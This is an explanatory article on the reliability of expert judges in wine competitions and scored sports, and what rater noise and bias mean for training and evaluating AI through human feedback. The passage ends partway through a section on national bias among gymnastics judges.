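# How consistent expert judgments are, and what that means for human oversight of AI

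## What does it mean for a judge to be consistent?

Expert judgment is a trained person's verdict on something that no instrument measures well, such as the quality of a wine, a skating routine or a research paper. Research on how much such verdicts vary goes back to at least 1909, as Bodington (2023) notes in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*. The variation matters wherever medals, money or careers depend on a verdict, and it now also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers use human verdicts to train and check AI systems.

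Suppose a computer scientist reads two reports on the same research question, each from a different AI system, and decides that report A is better than report B. This is a pairwise judgment, a verdict on which of two items is better. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank AI-written reports three at a time. An expert spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals. The researchers then split each ranking into pairwise judgments.

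Her verdict for A leaves four questions open.

A judge's self-consistency is how often she gives the same verdict on the same item or pair a second time. If she came back a week later with no memory of her first choice, she might choose differently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of AI assistants that remember their users, tested this with ten ordinary users, not experts. After three days, they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 pairs.

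Would a colleague pick A? That is inter-judge agreement, and among the five experts who ranked research reports it came to 55.0%. (Medical researchers have older names for these two properties, which *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* uses: intra-rater and inter-rater reliability.)

A judge is biased if her errors lean the same way each time. For example, she may favour long reports, or whichever report she reads first. Random errors have no consistent direction, and averaging many independent verdicts reduces them.

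Accuracy is how often a judge's verdicts match the right answer, so it only makes sense where there is one. We can check whether report A gets the running time of an algorithm wrong, but there may be no right answer about whether it reads better than another report.

Experts can show high self-consistency and high agreement and still be wrong. Suppose report A states a wrong result with great confidence, and report B gives the correct one with a lot of hedging. An expert who likes confident prose picks A, and picks it again a week later. Her colleague has the same taste and also picks A both times. The four verdicts agree, but they are all wrong. This worry is standard in the field. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people who label AI answers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

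In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person, can be consistent and still be biased by the order of the answers. They ran each judge on the same pairs three to five times, with the answers in both orders. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Because every answer appeared in both positions, neither position should have won more than about half the time, but with Qwen 3 8B one position won 69% of the time.

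When a question has a right answer, disagreement shows that someone is wrong. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is mistaken, an example the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony gives in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. But consistent judgments can still be wrong. Sibony's co-author, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, makes this point with colleagues in a passage that *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* applies to the courts.

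### How verdicts get into AI systems

The main route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training from human feedback for short. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on prompts paired with good answers. Then they show people two or more outputs for the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model on those choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score, which is higher for outputs that people would probably prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

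In that final stage the reward model stands in for people, and its only information about their preferences comes from the recorded choices. Random error in those choices tends to average out over a large enough collection. But if many raters share a bias, the reward model learns it as though it were part of quality, and the language model is then rewarded for satisfying it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may drift in the same direction, a shared bias that nobody has looked for. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet measured the effect.

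All of this assumes that people can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge well unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as how to align AI systems in training with only limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Proposed methods include giving the weaker overseer more computing resources and having capable AI systems debate each other in front of the overseer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both but cautions that they might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case, as of October 2026,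 of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

People most need consistent judges in specialised fields. Many readers can tell whether a chatbot's holiday itinerary makes sense, but very few can find the mistake in a dosing plan for a rare cancer, and those few are busy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a dependency trap in which people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgment is unreliable or hard to get, but need that same judgment to know whether the AI is reliable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the difficulty is worst for tasks that are easy to perform but hard to verify. The shortage of experts also hides inconsistency, because when a field can spare only one qualified person for a check, nobody learns whether a second would have disagreed.

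### Close pairs and distant pairs

A judge's consistency also depends on what she has to judge. The usual model of pairwise choice makes this exact. Ernst Zermelo first wrote it down in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose names it bears, rediscovered it in 1952; *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) tells the history. The model gives each item a hidden strength, here *a* for report A and *b* for report B, and sets

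$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(a-b))}$$

One way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula is to assume that each reading of a report gives the judge an impression equal to the report's strength plus some random error, and that she picks the report with the stronger impression. The formula follows if the errors have a particular bell-like distribution, called an extreme value distribution. The probability that she picks a given report then depends only on the gap between the two strengths, and is 50% when there is no gap. The table gives a few other cases, assuming the judge's two verdicts are independent.

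| Gap (a − b) | How often she picks A | How often two verdicts match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Every row describes the same judge, who looks erratic on the close pairs and dependable on the distant ones. Consistency also depends on the judge, because the gap is measured in units of her own random error. For the same pair, a colleague with twice the random error would face a gap of 1 instead of 2, and would repeat a verdict 61% of the time instead of 79%.

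Real judgments roughly follow this pattern. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, experts agreed on 55.3% of pairs from the two top-ranked systems and 73.1% of pairs from the best and worst systems. In the three-day repeat for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users stuck to 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). The difference is in the expected direction, but the counts are small enough that chance could explain it. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI rebuilds scientific figures as editable slides, has a larger set of comparisons. There, an automated judge agreed with people on 46.7% of pairs when its scores for the two entries were within two points of each other, and on 87.0% when they were more than ten points apart.

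An agreement figure depends on both the judges and the pairs they compare, so a researcher can raise it by picking easier pairs. Training from human feedback tends to use harder pairs, because developers often ask people to compare two outputs of the same model, which are likely to be close in quality.

Reward models build on the same formula. Developers adjust the model until the outputs that people chose get higher rewards than the ones they rejected, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, derives this procedure directly from Bradley-Terry. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding ten points to every output would change nothing, and a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. The formula is not a theory of what people value, because it puts everything on one scale and can't represent a judge who prefers A to B for its citations, B to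 C for its prose and C to A for its coverage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process.

### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Even this needs a rule for ties. The 55.0% for the research reports counts it as a disagreement when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. With a more lenient rule, Hwang and colleagues report, the figure rises to 82.9%. (They describe the rule as half credit for such pairs. Half credit could lift 55.0% to 77.5% at the very most, so the credit was presumably larger.)

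Percent agreement has a worse flaw, which is that judges can reach a high figure without looking. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give the case of 100 items of which 10 deserve a pass. A judge who fails everything will match the right answers 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

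Here $p_o$ is the agreement the judges reached, and $p_e$ is the agreement they would reach by guessing at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than this kind of guessing, and the judge who fails everything gets 0.

Suppose two judges each check the same 100 AI outputs, and each passes 90 of them.

| | Judge 2 passes | Judge 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
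| Judge 1 passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge 1 fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 82 passes and 2 fails, so $p_o$ is 0.84. Two people who each passed 90% of outputs at random would, on average, both pass 81 of the 100 (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each judge had passed half the outputs, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

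Whether 84% or 0.11 is the better description depends on what the judges are for. If their job is to catch bad outputs, 0.11 is better, because they agreed on only 2 of the 18 outputs that at least one of them failed. But if 90 of the outputs really are fine and both judges can see that, their agreement on the passes comes from skill, and kappa still treats it as luck. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* makes this objection, and adds that it is unrealistic to assume raters "always guess". The problem comes up often in AI safety work, where nearly every output may get the same label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures for that reason, which seems sensible.

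Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that researchers observe and $D_e$ the disagreement they would expect by chance. For the two judges above it comes to 0.12, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is range. It works for any number of judges, it tolerates missing verdicts, and on a five-point scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. By convention, as *MÖVE* (2026) notes, researchers take an alpha above 0.67 as acceptable and one above 0.80 as good.

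For scores, many studies use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between items}}{\text{variance between items} + \text{variance between judges} + \text{error variance}}$$

If the variance is 4 between items, 1 between judges and 3 in the residual, the ICC is 4/8, or 0.5. Some versions leave out the variance between judges, so a judge who marks every item one point lower doesn't reduce the ICC. The same scores then give 4/7, or 0.57. If the same judges score items that are closer in quality, with a variance of 1 between them, the full version falls to 1/5, or 0.2, even though the judges haven't changed. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the result depends on how far apart the items are.

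Figures from these different measures cannot be ranked together. The two judges in the table score 84% on one measure of consistency and 0.11 on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, reports 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 for one dataset. Norman and colleagues report about 85% agreement and a kappa near 0.48 for AI judges on a well-known set of chatbot answers, but the 85% leaves out every pair that people had called a tie, so part of the gap probably has nothing to do with chance. The 68.0% for lay users measures how often they repeated their own choices, while the 55.0% for experts measures how often they matched someone else's, on different material, so these figures don't show that lay users are steadier than experts.

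### Three kinds of noise

None of these statistics shows where the scatter comes from. Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a way to divide it in *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be identical. Bias is the average error, and noise is how much the errors vary around that average. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarises the arithmetic: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Noise itself has three parts, whose squares add up to noise squared.

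Level noise is the difference between judges in how strict they are on average. For example, one asylum judge turns down far more applicants than another in the same courthouse.

Stable pattern noise is differences between judges in what they respond to. In Sunstein's example from The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), one judge is reluctant to award benefits for depression but generous in awarding them for chronic pain, and another is the reverse.

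Occasion noise is the difference between a judge and herself. She is harsher when she is tired.

Only occasion noise limits self-consistency, because a judge's strictness and tastes stay the same from week to week. All three kinds of noise can lower agreement between judges who give scores. In pairwise judgments, level noise mostly cancels out, because a strict judge is equally strict with both reports. None of the three kinds includes bias that every judge shares, so a panel can have very little noise and still be wrong.

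To measure noise, the three propose a noise audit, which means giving the same cases to many people, having them answer independently, and comparing the answers. Sibony describes one at an investment firm, where two analysts who valued the same company from the same accounts differed by 44% on average, which the firm's leaders had not known. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applied the method to the human labels behind two tests of AI common sense and found enough noise to shift the estimated performance of systems such as ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant margin.

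The word "unwanted" matters a lot in the definition, especially for stable patterns. Among the experts who ranked research reports, one awarded medals in line with their own marks for relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Kahneman and his co-authors would count this difference as noise if the experts were supposed to be interchangeable. Hwang and colleagues think much of the disagreement they found reflects different ideas of what a good report is. If they are right, telling the experts to take more care would not have changed the 55.0% much.

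## Do wine judges give the same wine the same score twice?

Two experts may disagree about a wine because they have different ideas of quality, but that doesn't explain why one expert gives a wine a bronze medal and then, a few glasses later, gives the same wine a gold. Wine competitions are a good place to study this inconsistency because organisers can easily test for it by pouring the same wine more than once, without telling the judges, and comparing the scores.

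The best-known test comes from Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owned a small winery in northern California. He began studying competitions after his wines won at some and got nothing at others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow* (2009). *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) covers the California State Fair competition from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted a flight of 30 wines in which four wines appeared three times, always from the same bottle. Judges scored each wine from 80 to 100, and the score decided the medal.

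About 10% of the judges kept their scores for a repeated wine within one medal band. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold, or wider. The typical standard deviation of a judge's scores for one wine was 3.6 points, a large spread on a 20-point scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, a judge's scores for two pours of the same wine differ by about four points on average. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), whose rules many competitions follow, sets bronze at 80 points, silver at 85 and gold at 90. Under those rules, a judge with this much spread would give three pours of a wine in the middle of the silver range the same medal only about one time in six.

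Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Perhaps bad wines differ more from the rest than good wines differ from each other, which would make them easier to score the same way twice. The scoring scale may also contribute, since a judge who gives a wine the minimum score can't go lower next time.

An organiser who dropped the least consistent judges of 2005 would have gained little in 2006. Hodgson had 26 judges who served in both years, and their consistency in the first year did not predict their consistency in the second (the correlation was −0.01). But with only 26 judges, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4 could easily produce that figure. Each judge's result also rests on a dozen glasses, so it is uncertain by about a quarter in either direction, and two measurements that rough would correlate weakly even if some judges really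 are steadier than others.

In his 2023 survey of blind tasting, Bodington points out that three pours from one bottle can taste different because of the previous wine, a tired palate, exposure to air or a change of temperature. Some of the 3.6 points may therefore come from the conditions of the tasting, but the wine can get the wrong medal whatever the cause.

### Did the wine matter?

Hodgson also tested whether each panel's scores depended on the wine. He used analysis of variance, which splits the variation in scores into a part due to differences between the wines, a part due to differences between the judges, and a remainder. It then tests whether each of the first two parts is larger than chance would produce, given the size of the remainder.

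| What significantly affected the scores | Panels |
|---|---|
| Wine only | 30 |
| Wine and judge | 15 |
| Judge only | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

Hodgson concluded that only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine. But the wine had a statistically significant effect in 45 of the 65 panels. If it had made no difference in any of them, about three would have shown an effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

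The other 20 panels are weak evidence that quality did not affect the scores. Each panel had only four repeated wines, and four wines will sometimes be similar in quality. Suppose the true quality of the wines varies with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and each score adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3.6. If four judges score four wines three times each, the test would fail to detect any effect of the wine in about 28% of panels, or 18 out of 65, which is close to the 20 that Hodgson found. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that all the judges share the same tastes, but it shows that his data are compatible with quality affecting the scores in every panel.

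In 24 panels the judge had a significant effect, meaning that some members gave higher scores overall than others. This level noise does little harm within a panel, but it matters when strict and lenient panels score different groups of wines.

### Gold at one competition, nothing at the next

In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) compared awards rather than scores for more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won gold at least once, and 84% of those gold winners received no award in at least one other competition. Hodgson concluded that a gold at one competition does not predict a wine's chances at another.

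A wine that enters enough competitions will probably do badly at one of them, so the 84% is weaker evidence of inconsistent judging than it looks. A good wine might have a 30% chance of gold at any competition, a 50% chance of silver or bronze, and a 20% chance of nothing. Over seven competitions, it would have a 92% chance of winning at least one gold. Of such wines that win gold, 78% would also win nothing at one or more of the other competitions.

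A better test is to count how many golds each wine won. The physicist Leonard Mlodinow described it in a 2009 Wall Street Journal article, which *Fun With Statistics* reposts. Hodgson took wines that had entered the same number of competitions, say five, and charted how many had won no golds, one gold, two golds and so on. The chart nearly matched the one he would have got by flipping a coin weighted to land on heads 9% of the time, five times for each wine.

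However, competitions that reward quality can produce almost the same chart. The last column below shows what would happen if half the wines had a 14% chance of gold at each competition and the other half had a 4% chance, which also averages 9%.

| Golds in five competitions | Every wine at 9% | Half at 14%, half at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 64.3% |
| One | 30.9% | 27.6% |
| Two | 6.1% | 6.9% |
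| Three or more | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The better wines in the last column are three and a half times as likely to win gold as the others, but a bar chart would barely show it. The clearest sign of the difference would be wines that win repeatedly, but these are so rare that, among 1,000 wines, the two columns differ by about five in the number with three or more golds. Christopher Bitter re-examined the question in *Wine Competitions: Reevaluating the Gold Standard* (2017) and concluded that chance alone does not account for the golds.

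Organisers disliked Hodgson's result. Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's contest, told the Los Angeles Times that the idea that everything is chance was "hogwash". Joe Roberts, a wine educator and blogger, objected that contests differ in how well they are run and how well their judges taste, so a gold from a good contest could mean something and still look random when results from all contests are pooled. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, was not surprised by the findings and blamed a lack of training in sensory perception. Hodgson himself acknowledged another possible explanation, that wineries may send different samples to different competitions.

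Competitions also use different standards. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, compare five of the largest.

| Competition | Entries that win a medal | Medal for 90 points |
|---|---|---|
| Decanter World Wine Awards | 82% | Silver |
| Mundus Vini | 30% | Gold |
| International Wine Challenge | 71% | Silver |
| International Wine & Spirit Competition | 83% | Gold |
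| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | 30% | Gold |

Two of these competitions could agree on every wine's score and still award different medals if one were stricter. But a difference in strictness can't explain why golds at one would be completely unrelated to golds at the other, because wines that win gold at the stricter competition should also do well at the more lenient one.

### How closely the scores line up

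Scores carry more information than medals, and the judges look better when measured by scores. In data from the 2019 California State Fair, Bodington found that the correlations between two judges' scores for the same wines were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 means one judge's scores rise exactly in step with the other's.

*Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) used correlations to test 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. For most judges the correlation was strong and positive, but about 10% of them (five or six people) gave ratings that looked no different from random ones. This probably isn't due to a lack of data, because in panels of four each judge would have rated about 200 wines. However, the test measures agreement with other judges, so a judge with unusual but consistent tastes could fail it.

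*The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (Bodington, 2017) examined four tastings in which judges rated the same wine more than once without being told. Perfect consistency was rare. About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency and two-thirds within two ranks, closer than they would likely have come by chance. Their consistency depended on their skill, how the tasting worked, and how different the repeated wine was from the others.

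Hodgson's scatter of 3.6 points is compatible with these correlations. Like the ICC, they depend on how much the wines differ in quality. With the spread in quality of 2.4 points assumed above, two judges' scores would correlate at about 0.3, the bottom of Bodington's range. With a spread of 3.6 points, they would correlate at 0.5.

Self-consistency also limits how closely judges can agree with each other. If two equally consistent judges make independent random errors and their scores correlate at 0.6, each must repeat her own scores with a correlation of at least 0.6. Any self-consistency above that level reflects a difference in taste. Robert Ashton's *Reliability and consensus of experienced wine judges* (2012) found that wine judges matched their own earlier scores better than they matched each other's, and did worse on both counts than experts in other professions.

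*Judging reliability at wine and water competitions* (Berg, Mascha and Capehart, 2022) summarises earlier research, which also finds that wine judges agree more than chance would predict but less than experts in other fields judging within their own speciality. Berg and her co-authors also studied an annual international competition for bottled water, and even there the judges generally agreed more than chance would predict. Comparisons between professions need some care, because a doctor may see patients who range from healthy to dying, while winemakers mostly send competitions their better wines, which are harder to tell apart.

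### What a blind tasting doesn't hide

Hiding the label removes one obvious source of shared bias, and Bodington's survey describes several that remain.

Judges' expectations can affect their ratings. In a 2014 study, Ashton found that judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they were from California, and Californian wines lower when told they were from New Jersey. Judges in a blind competition don't know the producer, but they may still know a good deal about the wine. The form at the California State Fair lists each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar next to the space for the rating. Bodington considers it debatable whether this counts as blind, and says nobody has yet tested how it affects ratings.

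Tasting order can also affect a wine's score. Experiments in the 1950s found such an effect for the wines that judges tasted first. In a 2009 study by Mantonakis and colleagues, whether a wine came first or last swayed knowledgeable tasters more than less knowledgeable ones. Some judges also say they are tempted to mark up a dry, acidic wine because it is refreshing after several sweet ones, though this evidence is only anecdotal.

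This doubt applies to the most famous blind tasting, the 1976 Judgment of Paris, where Californian wines beat celebrated French ones. The judges rated each wine as they came to it, and the organisers have never disclosed the order, so nobody knows how much it affected the result. Chateau Montelena had the highest total score among the whites, but only one of the other nine divided the judges more.

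Medal thresholds also distort scores. Bodington and Malfeito-Ferreira (2017) examined 8,400 ratings under the OIV rules and found spikes just below the cut-offs for bronze, silver and gold. Presumably, many of those judges chose the medal first and then a score to match. At another competition, which used scores from 50 to 100, ratings clustered at nearly every five-point interval. Bodington concludes that such scores may be better read as ranked categories than as measurements, in which case the difference between 89 and 90 can mean much more than the difference between 87 and 88.

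Judges may also face commercial pressure. Some have told Bodington that competition officials asked them to award more golds to please current entrants and attract future ones, but he knows of no published analysis documenting the effect.

Biases like these can also raise the correlations between judges. If four judges taste the same sharp white after the same sweet wines and all score it higher as a result, their scores will be more correlated. Some of the agreement at the California State Fair may therefore come from shared influences.

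### Correcting the scores afterwards

A competition that can't make its judges steadier can still change what it does with their scores. De Nicolò and Dubois tried this with 124 dry white and 340 dry red wines from the 2022 Citadelles du Vin competition in France. Nine juries scored the whites and 18 scored the reds, with five judges in each jury. (Their work belongs to a longer line of models, including one by Cao and Stokes from 2010, that treat a score as true quality plus the judge's bias.)

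Their first step deals with judges who are strict or lenient, or who use more or less of the scale. They subtract a judge's average from each of her scores and divide by her standard deviation, which gives a z-score. They then average the z-scores that a jury gave each wine and convert the result back to the usual scale:

$$S = \mu + \sigma \times (\text{average z-score})$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score in the whole competition and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the wines' original scores. A judge who scores everything between 84 and 88 now has as much influence as one whose scores range from 70 to 95.

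The average scores of the red wine juries ranged from 81.4 to 91.0, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If all juries were equally strict and received their wines at random, their averages would typically vary by less than a point. The correction for strictness assumes that every jury received equally good wines, so it would unfairly lower the scores of an unusually strong group.

The new scores changed who won. With medals for roughly the top quarter of wines, 8 of the 31 white winners dropped out and 8 other wines replaced them. Among the reds, about a third of the winners changed. (The paper's counts of reds that gained and lost medals don't quite add up, but each comes to about a third.)

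De Nicolò and Dubois also report that the standard deviation of the wines' scores fell, from 3.2 to 2.4 points for whites and from 3.6 to 2.7 for reds. They interpret this partly as a lower risk for winemakers, whose results now depend less on which jury they get. But the drop would happen anyway. With five judges, averaging z-scores multiplies the standard deviation by

$$\sqrt{0.2 + 0.8r}$$

where $r$ is the average correlation between judges on the same jury. This factor is below 1 unless the judges agree perfectly, and it gets smaller as they agree less. Five judges who scored at random would produce a drop of about 55%, a bigger "improvement" than the real judges managed. The formula is still useful, because we can run it backwards to find how well the judges agreed. It gives an average correlation of 0.43 for the whites and 0.46 for the reds, well inside the range that Bodington found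 in California.

The second step is meant to stop competitions from giving different medals to wines that the judges couldn't tell apart. For each jury, De Nicolò and Dubois calculate the smallest difference between two wines' scores that would be statistically significant. It ranges from 1.4 to 2.7 points and averages about 2, so a wine with 91 points is not reliably better than one with 89.5, even though a gold cut-off at 90 would separate them. They then divide every score by a common gap of about this size and round down. Wines with the same result are in the same quality class. They adjust the gap until the top three classes contain the right number of medal winners. With this method, one white wine wins gold instead of six, and six reds win gold instead of 17.

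Wines with close scores can still fall into different classes. With a gap of 2 points, a wine scoring 90.1 is in the same class as one scoring 91.9 but not one scoring 89.9. Fitting the gap to a quota of medals also weakens its link to statistical significance. For the whites, the final gap is 1.65 points, less than the average significant difference of 1.94.

Neither step reduces the scatter that Hodgson measured. If a judge gives three pours of the same wine 84, 88 and 92, subtracting her average score from each leaves them just as far apart. A competition would need more consistent judges or more scores for each wine to distinguish between wines more finely.

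## How accurate and how fair are judges in gymnastics, skating and other scored sports?

Gymnastics judges, unlike wine judges, have a rulebook that sets a deduction for each kind of mistake, called the Code of Points. They must also pass exams before they can judge major events. Several judges mark the same routine at the same time, and in many sports the federation publishes every mark. If detailed rules and training can make experts agree, the effect should be visible in sport. AI developers hope for the same effect when they write guidelines for the people who rate AI outputs.

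Scored sports provide less evidence about whether a judge would give the same routine the same score twice, because live judges almost never mark a routine again. When the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) re-marks a routine from video, a technical committee does it rather than the original judge. Most of the evidence is therefore about how much judges' scores differ from one another and in which direction they are biased.

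### Scoring the judges

The FIG grades its own judges with a statistical program that two researchers in Switzerland, Hugues Mercier and Sandro Heiniger, redesigned. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, describe how it works. They used 21 international and continental competitions from 2013 to 2016, ending with the Rio Olympics. Artistic gymnastics, the discipline with the bars, beam and vault, supplied 78,696 marks for 11,940 performances. The marks are for execution, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. (Other judges assess difficulty, which the analysis leaves out.)

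The two researchers needed a correct mark for each routine to measure the judges' errors against. The FIG's video reviews did not cover every routine, so the researchers used the median of all the judges' marks instead. One biased or careless judge hardly changes the median. But if most of the panel misses the same fault, the median is wrong, and the one judge who saw the fault appears to have made the error. The median also makes the panel look slightly more accurate than it is, because when the number of judges is odd, at least one of them always has a measured error of exactly zero.

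The errors turned out to depend on how good the routine was. These are the typical errors (standard deviations) in men's artistic gymnastics:

| Median mark | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Judges are more accurate on good routines, probably because these contain fewer mistakes to miss. But the best gymnasts are closer together in quality, which makes them hard to rank. If two men deserve 9.0 and 9.1, a single judge with a typical error of 0.15 would put them in the right order only about two times in three.

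Mercier and Heiniger then divide each error by the typical error for a routine of that quality:

$$m = \frac{s - c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $s$ is the judge's mark, $c$ is the median, and $\sigma(c)$ is the typical error at that level, which they read off a smooth curve fitted to the data. A judge who gives 7.3 to a gymnast who deserves 7.0 gets an $m$ of about 1, which is ordinary. The same 0.3 error at 9.5 gives an $m$ of 3.3. To get a judge's overall marking score, they square all her $m$ values, average them and take the square root. A perfect judge scores 0 and an average one about 1. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so errors of 1, 1, 1 and 3 give a marking score of 1.7, although their average is 1.5.

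They fit a separate curve for each apparatus, because some are harder to judge. Marks vary more on the pommel horse than on the vault, and the FIG thinks it highly unlikely that pommel horse judges are simply less competent.

### Who judges best?

Mercier and Heiniger found significant differences among judges, even though most of the judges in their data held the FIG's highest qualification. They plot these differences but don't summarize in one number how much better the best judges are than the rest. Their program tracks some judges over thousands of marks, so luck should explain much less of the differences than it could in Hodgson's wine study, where each judge's result was based on a dozen glasses.

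The FIG's attempt to pick better judges did not work. It drew ordinary panel judges at random from accredited candidates, but it chose two "reference judges" by hand and gave them extra power. If the reference judges' marks were close enough to each other and their average was far enough from the panel's, the gymnast's mark became the midpoint between the two averages. Each reference judge then controlled a quarter of the mark, compared with a sixth for each of the three panel judges whose marks counted. The reference judges were no more accurate than the panel judges in artistic gymnastics or any other discipline, and in some of the others they were less accurate. The outside panels and senior juries that the FIG used to check marks during competitions were no more accurate either.

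Female judges were about 15% more accurate than male judges in artistic gymnastics. The comparison isn't quite fair, because women judge almost only women's events, where routines have eight elements instead of ten, and they train for four apparatus instead of six. In trampoline, where women and men have the same training and judge the same routines, the gap was smaller but still present. Mercier and Heiniger suspect that far more girls than boys take up the sport, which leaves more good female candidates for judging.

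An older version of the program also graded judges on whether they ranked the best gymnasts in the right order. To test this, the two researchers simulated 1,000 average judges marking the eight finalists in the men's floor exercise at Rio. Simply counting swapped places treats a swap between gymnasts 0.1 points apart the same as one between gymnasts a full point apart. When they weighted swaps by the gap in points, the result largely repeated the marking score. When they also gave extra weight to the top places, the measure penalized good judges for one small error near the podium and rewarded erratic judges who got lucky. The FIG stopped grading judges on rank order, and it insists that a judge who orders everyone correctly but is always too strict has not applied the rules.

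### Seven sports and dressage

A companion paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018), applied the method to eight sports: gymnastics, diving, figure skating, ski jumping, artistic swimming, freestyle skiing, snowboarding and dressage. In all but dressage, judges agreed more closely as performances approached perfection. In sports with many aborted attempts, such as diving and snowboarding, they also agreed about the worst performances. Most of the disagreement was over middling performances.

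In dressage, where a rider guides a horse through set movements, judges agreed most about average performances and disagreed more as quality rose. This held at every level of competition in the data and from every judging position around the arena. A dressage analytics company found a similar pattern for individual movements, so judges apparently differ over what a pirouette worth 9.0 looks like. Heiniger and Mercier say the simplest explanation is that judges have different ideas of what makes a performance better than average.

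Unlike gymnastics judges, dressage judges seem to agree less about better performances. Hodgson's wine judges were also less consistent about wines they liked, although he measured whether they repeated their own scores, not whether they agreed with each other. A list of deductions helps judges agree about excellence when excellence mostly means an absence of mistakes, but it helps less when a top mark depends on elegance.

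### Favouring compatriots

A judge's lean towards athletes from her own country is the most studied bias in sport. Researchers had already found it in artistic gymnastics at the 1984 Olympics and in rhythmic gymnastics at the 2000 Olympics. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, measured it with a model that separates it from other errors. In simplified form:

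$$s = c + (\mu + \beta N)\,\sigma(c) + \varepsilon$$

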